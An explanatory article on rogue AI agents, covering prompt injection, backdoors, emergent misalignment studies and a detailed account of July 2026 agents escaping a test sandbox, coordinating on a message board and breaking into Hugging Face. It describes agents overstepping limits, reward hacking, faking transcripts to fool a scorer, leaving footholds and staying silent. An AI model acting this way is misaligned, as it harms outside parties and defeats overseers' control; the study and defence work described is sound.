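# Rogue AI agents: how fine-tuning, third-party components and emergent behaviour cause them, what detection misses, and how to design a kill switch

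## What a rogue agent is and how one arises

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run code, send messages, change records, spend money or take other actions. A rogue agent is one that acts outside the authority given to it by its operator, meaning whoever runs the agent and answers for what it does. Attackers can cause this by altering the model or planting a harmful component in the software around it. It can also happen without an attacker, because training produced behaviour nobody asked for or because several agents affected one another in ways nobody foresaw.

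### The parts of an agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices from its suppliers. For each invoice, the agent finds the purchase order, compares the amounts and the supplier's details, and either releases the payment or passes the case to a clerk.

The *model* in this agent is a large file of numbers, called weights, that takes in text and produces text. It cannot pay anyone or look up a purchase order itself. To do either, it writes a short request in an agreed format. The *harness*, which is ordinary software, checks the request against any rules the company has set, runs it, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another request, and the cycle repeats until the invoice is finished. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* makes the same division and places the power to act in the harness.

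The *tools* are the functions the harness can run: a mailbox reader, the purchase-order lookup, the supplier database and the bank's payment service. *Credentials* are the passwords and keys those tools use to log in. *Memory* is whatever the agent keeps from one invoice to the next, such as a note that a certain supplier always bills freight separately. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, call the harness "scaffolding" and add the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, as another place where things go wrong.

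Suppose the company lets the agent pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 when the invoice matches the order, and requires it to leave everything else to a person. The agent's bank key may well work for any payee and any amount, and much of the trouble comes from this gap between what the agent is allowed to do and what it can do. OWASP, a security community, recommends narrowing the gap through "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) explains as granting only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires.

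### Judging by behaviour and authority

If the invoice agent pays a $4,000 bill that matches its order, it has kept within its authority, even if the goods later turn out to be worthless and the company loses money. If it pays $14,000 without asking anyone, it has exceeded its authority. Neither judgement requires working out the agent's intent. Ezell and colleagues similarly describe "cognitive errors" in agents as observable flaws in output or behaviour, and decline to infer a human-like mental state from them. Defining "rogue" by authority requires somebody to set down the agent's authority beforehand. Otherwise, people will argue afterwards about whether the agent went rogue or merely did something unwelcome.

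The best-known formal definition comes from OWASP (2025), the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes ranked lists of software risks. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, released in December with input from more than 100 contributors, lists "Rogue Agents" as the tenth entry, ASI10. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leads, defines them as compromised or malicious agents that "deviate from intended goals, collude, self-replicate, or hijack workflows", and so become insider threats. That slide is still marked as a release candidate. A later slide describes the agent as becoming "misaligned or compromised". An agent is misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its makers or operator want, even without an outsider's involvement. The launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*,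 also includes misalignment in its description: "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

The term "rogue agent" covers both sabotaged agents and badly trained ones. Cybersecurity News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* reports OWASP's reasoning from a later document, which is that safety and security are no longer separable disciplines once a system has autonomy and tools. The invoice agent supports this, since the money leaves the account whether the agent was sabotaged or badly trained, and the company has the same few ways to stop it.

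People disagree about how much ASI10 requires. Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, interpret it as requiring persistent, undetected operation across an environment, so they rule it out for a coding agent on a single machine. That reading is hard to reconcile with OWASP's own example, which involves one coding agent whose user found out what it had done. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing. Sotiropoulos adds that it then produced misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. The case clearly meets the test of authority because the instructions were explicit, whether or not the agent "hid" anything.

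### Misuse and injected instructions

A clerk who enters a false purchase order and has the agent pay an accomplice against it is misusing the agent. The agent did what the company set it up to do, and the remedy is to take away the clerk's login. The distinction between misuse and a rogue agent is less clear if the clerk asks for $40,000, which is over the agent's limit, and the agent pays it. The clerk is still the wrongdoer, but the company never allowed clerks to lift the limit, so the agent has also exceeded its authority. The distinction is even less clear when an intruder takes over the agent entirely. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, has a separate label for misuse, but its rule for ASI10 also covers agents that an adversary operates.

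Injected instructions are harder to separate. A prompt injection is text, placed in material the agent reads, that the model treats as an instruction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists user messages, system prompts, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents as entry points. The invoice agent faces this risk all day because invoices come from strangers. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the email. Kumar and colleagues classify that case as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

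By the bare definition, a payment made under an injected instruction is also outside the agent's authority. But the fault is in the invoice that carried the instruction rather than in the agent, so deleting the invoice and starting a fresh session returns the agent to its earlier state. OWASP lists this risk separately as ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack". PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's glossary page, makes much the same distinction, saying that an injection may start the drift, while ASI10 concerns how the agent acts afterwards.

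Memory blurs this division. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and still influenced it weeks later. If the invoice agent saves "this supplier's new account is verified" to its notes, deleting the invoice no longer helps, because the fault is now inside the agent. Sotiropoulos names repeated injections among the causes of ASI10. When a payment goes out, the company probably can't tell a temporary injection from a lasting change, but either is a reason to halt the agent.

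### How a model comes by its behaviour

In *pretraining*, a developer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and adjusts its weights slightly after each error. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular job. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, perhaps ten thousand old invoices with the correct decision attached. It can shift weights throughout the model, and Ezell and colleagues note that these changes can have unintended side effects.

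An *adapter* is a small set of added weights that fine-tunes a model by training far fewer numbers. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original grid of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the adapter holds 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many. Because adapters are so small, people can easily copy, share and swap them. A check that the base model's file is intact will pass even when a new adapter has changed what the agent does.

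In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to show the model a right answer, which makes the method attractive but can also let the model score well in ways the designers did not intend. This is called *reward hacking*. For example, if the invoice agent earned a point for every invoice it closed without a complaint, recording a doubtful invoice as "matched" would earn as much as checking it.

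Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation of an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained an explicit plan to cheat by skipping the software tests. They also caution that training that penalises a model for reasoning about reward hacking can lead it to hide the behaviour, and that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

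### Three routes to a rogue invoice agent

Trend Micro's earlier *Rogue AI Part 4* sorted these cases by who caused the trouble, at what stage, and whether by accident or on purpose. The same criteria separate three ways the invoice agent could go wrong.

**Someone alters the model.** A contractor who prepares the fine-tuning data could include examples that teach the model to pass one supplier's invoices unchecked. Further training meant to produce harmful behaviour is called *adversarial fine-tuning*. If the behaviour appears only when a particular input (the *trigger*) is present, it is a *backdoor*, and the agent will correctly handle every test invoice that lacks the trigger. Training on a narrow task can also bring out broad harmful behaviour that nobody requested (*emergent misalignment*). Anyone who could change the training data, the weights or the release process is a suspect, including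 the firm that supplied the model.

The evidence is in those same places: the training examples, the record of who changed what, the exact model and adapter versions, and the agent's answers before and after the change. The payment log will show a bad payment but not its cause, because the payment tool worked properly. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a change log for every model version, covering data, training methods and scaffolding. The log should cover scaffolding and prompts because changes to them can produce a similar result even when the weights stay the same. In May 2025, an edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

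**A component turns out to be malicious.** The company installs a plug-in that validates bank account numbers. Its supplier is dishonest, or somebody has broken into the supplier's systems and tampered with an update. The plug-in's own code may misuse the access it receives, in which case the model's reasoning will look normal because the model had no part in it. The plug-in may also return text that steers the model. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a tool's output suggests follow-up actions, and the agent mistakes them for part of the workflow and carries them out with its own valid credentials.

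For this route an investigator needs the plug-in's identity and version, the text it returned, the access it held and its network traffic. If the model did take part, *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to trace the strange goal back to an outside input, a poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message from another agent, then work forwards to confirm that it drove the actions. This requires logs that preserve the links between these steps. The routes can overlap, since an adapter downloaded from a stranger is both a third-party component and a change to the model. OWASP's supply-chain entry, ASI04, covers both models and tools.

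**In some cases, nobody designed the behaviour.** One example is the agent that learned to record doubtful invoices as matched. Less obviously, several changes that are harmless individually can cause a failure together. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that the cause had not been obvious, and that changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may have produced the flattery in combination.

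Several agents together can also behave unexpectedly. For example, a records agent might misread an email and mark a supplier's bank account as changed. The invoice agent then relies on that record to make a payment, and a third agent, which chases late payments, speeds up the next one. Each agent did its own job reasonably well. OWASP lists the spread of one error through linked agents as a separate risk, ASI08. But agents can also start to act together, as when about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

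When an agent goes rogue by this route, there may be no culprit, only people who chose the scoring rule, the permissions and the connections between agents. The evidence is therefore scattered across the scoring rule, the training and test records, the chains of thought and the time-stamped messages between agents. An investigator who looks only for a tampered file will find nothing and may wrongly close the case.

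Many published cases of real harm by AI systems involved no adversary. Of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected, 92 are failures with no adversary, and 87 of those did real harm. Some involve robots and vehicles. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself acted, and 81 of these involved real harm. Of those 81, 34 had no adversary and 44 came from attacks or attempted attacks in the wild. The records cover only what people chose to publish, so they don't measure how often agents fail. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. Still, they point out that InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test cases for agents, consists entirely of attacks through injected text, so an agent could pass every case without being tested for failures that involve no adversary.

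### Noticing and stopping

However the invoice agent went rogue, the company may struggle to notice and to stop it. A $9,000 payment to an approved supplier is routine for the agent, and Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a security vendor's training lesson, warns that each action of a rogue agent can look reasonable while the harm lies in the pattern. Typing "stop" only adds text to the model's input. Homeland Security Newswire observes that even a convincing instruction is of little use while the agent can still use its tools, and the invoice agent's tools include a working key to the company's bank account.

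## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: cause, missed warnings and shutdown

In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop agents that already held working keys to its own systems and to another company's. During a test of hacking ability, the agents had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were inside its systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July and was still finding copies of the models ten days later.

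Most of the public evidence comes from two documents published on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI with a timeline in UTC, often to the minute. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote it with a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model access, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report.

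Their agreement covered the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, but not the earlier training incidents, the safeguards or OpenAI's own response. The account of the missed warnings and the shutdown therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, although the company says it brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

### Tasks that no model could solve

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each task gives an agent a target program and a particular weakness in it, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally. According to METR, this store did not hide one user's activity from another, so agents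 that OpenAI meant to isolate could notice each other and write to each other there.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of them (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' improvised message board. METR cites a higher estimate from ExploitGym's creators, who think 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. Both figures may be right because, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, so an agent could pass a task without using the intended weakness.

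METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents. It also let some agents reason far more than its products allow, and found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board.

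OpenAI reviewed the training transcripts and found many cases of reward hacking. One agent, which had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy, got into the place where the copy was stored and submitted it as its own work. Another had to set the time on a social media post but had no button for it, so it took control of the machine and changed the time directly. Both earned a reward, and this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over one training run. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those passing on data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that agents generalised this behaviour from training with an approved collaboration tool.

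OpenAI reports similar behaviour in ordinary training runs two months before the incident, including on a spreadsheet task, and says that broken tasks are difficult to avoid in training at this scale. This makes it hard to fully accept its description of the incident as the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". METR mentions improvised message boards among other companies' agents, linking to an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, Anthropic and Meta later said that their own systems had also gone rogue.

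### Warnings from May to July

The first known message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it couldn't reach and left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for installing software, so they didn't have to break into anything to read or leave notes.

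On 26 May, agents reached the open internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the board and the forbidden internet access. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI let the evaluation run anyway.

A month later, on 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package store and created accounts for themselves. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

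This was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in. The alert had worked, the responders had found the right cause, and the first intrusion at Hugging Face was still two weeks away. OpenAI has not explained the advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees. An outsider can't tell whether the people on call lacked the authority to stop the test or thought that breaking things was normal for a hacking test, and the two failures need different remedies.

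The agents kept their access for another week. Late on 4 July their traffic overloaded the package store and took it down. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and signs that agents had taken over the store as administrators. The responders took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July they had built a replacement, removed the shared login from new research workloads and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators.

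These repairs were sensible, and METR reports that switching to the new store erased the old messages. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not then know about the message board or understand its significance. Somebody at OpenAI had known about the board since late May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June.

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The repairs had closed specific holes but had not changed the model. OpenAI notes that it had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board and internet access were available, so fresh agents, starting with an empty board, soon found another way to do the same thing.

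*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI has admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

### From the message board to Hugging Face

The most important board began late on 8 July, when an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for ideas. METR counted about 1,200 agents on it and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. Some agents became organisers. One sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and others recruited agents near the end of their budgets for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own runs.

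Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. METR understands that submitting those answers would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer reached by the wrong method. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for a way to deceive this scorer, which OpenAI had apparently never set up.

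That search led to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' logins exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July agents extracted the first internal data from Hugging Face, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on its machines. In under 13 hours they went from having access to one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production workers in total and downloaded four private code repositories.

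About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. Their written reasoning often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside the task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back from particular steps or objected to them, but the objections rarely changed much. In one case, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

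No agent told a human, and METR found only three to six cases across all its transcripts in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it, and some raised the matter on the message board instead. Operators who hope that agents will report one another should at least give them a way to do so, though it's far from clear that these agents would have used it.

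The attack slowed before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process killed them, but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

#### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", but METR thinks they mainly wanted information about the scorer. METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer or its source code, and 89 showed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When METR assigned each agent one primary motive, it was interest in the scorer for about 60 per cent and interest in solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent.

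These percentages are uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, made the classifications, and METR says it had no time to check them carefully. METR also says the two motives were often hard to separate. Still, METR's account fits the rest of the evidence better, because the agents already had the answers and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The difference affects what would prevent a repeat. If the agents wanted solutions, keeping solutions off the internet would remove much of their reason to break in. It would do little to stop an agent trying to learn how it will be scored, since almost any system might contain a clue.

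The same belief about the scorer led agents to tamper with their own transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of its set, in which agents had faked the record of what a tool did. All the fakes were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found the fakes in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, so the two organisations may mean different logs. An investigator should compare an agent's transcript with a record that the agent cannot reach.

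### Stopping the runs

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about odd use of the package store's access rights, but nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline of the following hours shows how much agents can do after an alert before they are stopped.

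| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents break out of a container and take control of the machine beneath it |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package store |
| 17:34 | Agents solve an evaluation task |
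| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |

The first stop came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The administrator account still existed more than seven hours after the shutdown began. Such an account is a *foothold*, meaning anything an agent leaves behind that lets action continue or resume.

Agents in a separate run had already exploited footholds that day. They ran on a different internal model, related to OpenAI's forthcoming Astra but with different later training. They found key material and code that earlier agents had left in an openly readable part of the package store, and used them to make themselves administrators again. They needed no surviving account, because a stolen signing key can produce valid new credentials until its owner replaces it. Stopping every agent in the first group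 would not have protected against the second unless OpenAI also found what the first group had left behind and changed the keys.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods (groups of running containers) that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that had formed part of the message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts. By the end of the day, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from launching and cut the research environment's access to the internet. It later removed the package store from that environment.

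Staff also found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. This match, found nine days after the first intrusion, meant that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop the test. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family and locked the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running the model) for the research model and others derived from it. OpenAI doesn't explain what was left to stop after the 23 July report. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), which had been receiving little traffic.

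A research model may exist in many versions, run by different people for different purposes. Halting one evaluation leaves the others running. Unless the operator already has a list of every copy and who is using it, staff have to compile one during the emergency, and they are most likely to miss the copies that are rarely used.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is extending its automated monitoring of chains of thought and tool use to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. Before the incident, the monitoring focused on staff use of coding agents. The new system is supposed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

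That last rule most directly addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff correctly understood what was happening but let the run continue. Anyone who wants to continue a run must now justify doing so. OpenAI is also defining which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may pause or end a run.

The 30-minute notification is only a goal so far. OpenAI is still building the software that would terminate an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and the tools to halt every run of a given type across the company. The two half-hours could add up to an hour before a pause. That is much shorter than the delay on 19 July, but longer than the 49 minutes agents took that day to go from controlling a machine to creating an administrator account.

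OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the first leak of internal data, that alert would have come before the agents posted the 14 logins. But OpenAI was judging its own system in hindsight, when it knew what to look for. It has not published the test behind the claim or said how many false alarms the monitor would have raised, and METR's investigation did not cover the claim. An earlier alert would have helped only if the response had been better than the one in June.

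### How the test differed from OpenAI's products

The agents ran without several controls that OpenAI uses in public products. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents also had plainer system prompts and lacked auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding product Codex in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run.

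In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running a model with Codex's harness and system prompt could reduce its tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1 per cent of the earlier rate. OpenAI also found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it tested. METR did not investigate the question but thinks the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

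So the incident is weak evidence of how an ordinary customer's agent behaves. It is stronger evidence of what a developer may be running internally, where the safeguards are thinner and the models can be newer. A hundredfold reduction also does not remove the risk when agents share what they find. As a rough illustration, 1 per cent of 700 attackers is seven, and a single agent found and posted the Hugging Face logins.

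The public account has changed since OpenAI first disclosed the incident on 21 July. Metz and Stone reported new details from the August report, including that the unreleased model did most of the work and that an OpenAI team had noticed agents on the internet in late May. The incident now looks like the result of behaviour that had been developing for about two months, rather than the sudden escape during one test that it first appeared to be. METR also substantially revised its report after OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts for its third visit. Its first two visits had relied on about 285 selected transcripts.

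Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more alarming than the new details. METR acknowledges that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so its researchers had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

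## Checking what fine-tuning changed in a model

OpenAI's repairs in early July left the model itself unchanged. An operator who fine-tunes a model, or buys one already fine-tuned by somebody else, needs to know what the training did. Reading the training examples can be badly misleading, because a narrow set of examples can change how a model behaves on subjects they never mention.

Fine-tuning can shift weights throughout a model, so training it on invoices may also change how it answers medical questions or chooses which file to delete. Many different weight changes would make the answers in the training set more likely, and a change that affects only how the model handles invoices can get the same training score as one that affects almost everything it does.

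### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, which the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, without comment or warning.

The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to score the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The tuned model gave harmful answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent or illegal advice. The rate of harmful answers was about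 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

They also trained comparison models on secure code, on examples of complying with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code but with the user asking for flawed code, for example to teach a class. None of these models became broadly misaligned in the same way. The teaching version is the most informative because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up on the intent the examples imply, which in the original set is to give flawed code to someone who didn't ask for it.

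The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers had picked because the questions produced interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen before the experiment.

### Replications and failures

Schreiber and Goldstein ran a much larger test, with 240 prompts and more than a million answers. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two models that showed it in both runs each had more than 200 billion weights.

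Smaller models can also become misaligned, depending on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite misalignment rates for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, of 0 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code and about 42 per cent after medical fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set caused more misalignment than insecure code did. When a user needed money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and a reviewer is also more likely to miss them.

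Other results are weaker. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) mentions a study of open-weight models that found rates well under 1 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models and found that susceptibility varied across almost the full range of its measure. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, but newer models were not consistently better. Results vary too much for an operator to safely predict the effect of fine-tuning from someone else's experiment.

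Most of these studies tested models only by asking them questions. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested a model that could use tools. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of tool use generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some records, an agent terminated another agent's process or opened resources without permission. Dixit then placed the tuned model in a scenario where it could leak confidential information.

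| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| A public tool-use set | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful records | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit thinks the instruction to write harmful records had shaped each entire record, perhaps through the choice or order of the tools. The study covers one model and a single prompt per scenario, so the exact rates may differ with other models or prompts. But a company that buys tool-use records and deletes the alarming steps has little reason to think that what remains is safe.

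### The persona explanation

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes personas as types of people that a model can act like because of the text it learned from. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o using a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations into features. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations and often corresponds to a recognisable theme.

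"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compared the activity of about 2.1 million features before and after training on bad data and selected 1,000 whose activity had risen. It then *steered* the model with each one, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations and checking whether behaviour changed. The feature with the strongest effect is most active, in ordinary text, on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o caused harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them.

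The proposed mechanism begins in pretraining, when a model learns to continue the words of all sorts of people, including villains. Strengthening the direction for a villain is an efficient way to make bad advice more likely, but it also makes the villain's other behaviour more likely.

The steering tests are good evidence because they change the cause and observe the effect. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, which gives the model a score for each answer. A score carries too little information to describe a villain, so the model had probably learned to represent one before this training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, and the researchers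 traced the features to web documents about villains and domination.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow training erodes a model's existing safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein's results partly support this, since models that began better aligned deteriorated more. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a base model that had only been pretrained, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* suggests that both things happen. Training on bad advice strengthened the harmful personas and weakened a feature tied to the model's usual assistant manner, and restoring that one feature brought misalignment below 1 per cent.

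### How far retraining reverses it

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then retrained it briefly on secure code. Misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent after 35 steps, or 120 examples by their count. Retraining it on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5 per cent. Some other misaligned behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the unrelated data may only have suppressed the problem.

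*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to correct the model and protect it from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the protection disappeared and they could misalign the repaired model again.

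*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that retraining a model on good data, or diluting bad training data with good, could leave a model that passes standard tests but still misbehaves in certain contexts. Retraining is still worth doing, but the operator should check the retrained model as thoroughly as the original.

Stopping training earlier may prevent misalignment. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90 per cent of the skill they were training. They counted misalignment as absent if the model showed no statistically significant difference from one trained on secure code, so they could have missed a small effect. Betley and colleagues were more pessimistic about early stopping after studying a model with 32 billion weights.

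### Removing safeguards on purpose

People can also fine-tune a model to stop it refusing harmful requests, which differs from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that models tuned this way would help with harmful requests but did not give malicious answers to innocent questions, whereas models tuned on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests. A test therefore needs both harmful requests, to check that the model still refuses them, and innocent questions, to catch problems such as violent advice to a bored user.

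Safeguards can also disappear without sabotage. Dixit cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on a small set of openly harmful examples overcame safety training, and fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples also weakened it, though less. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly found that agents trained on apparently harmless data failed to refuse harmful tasks.

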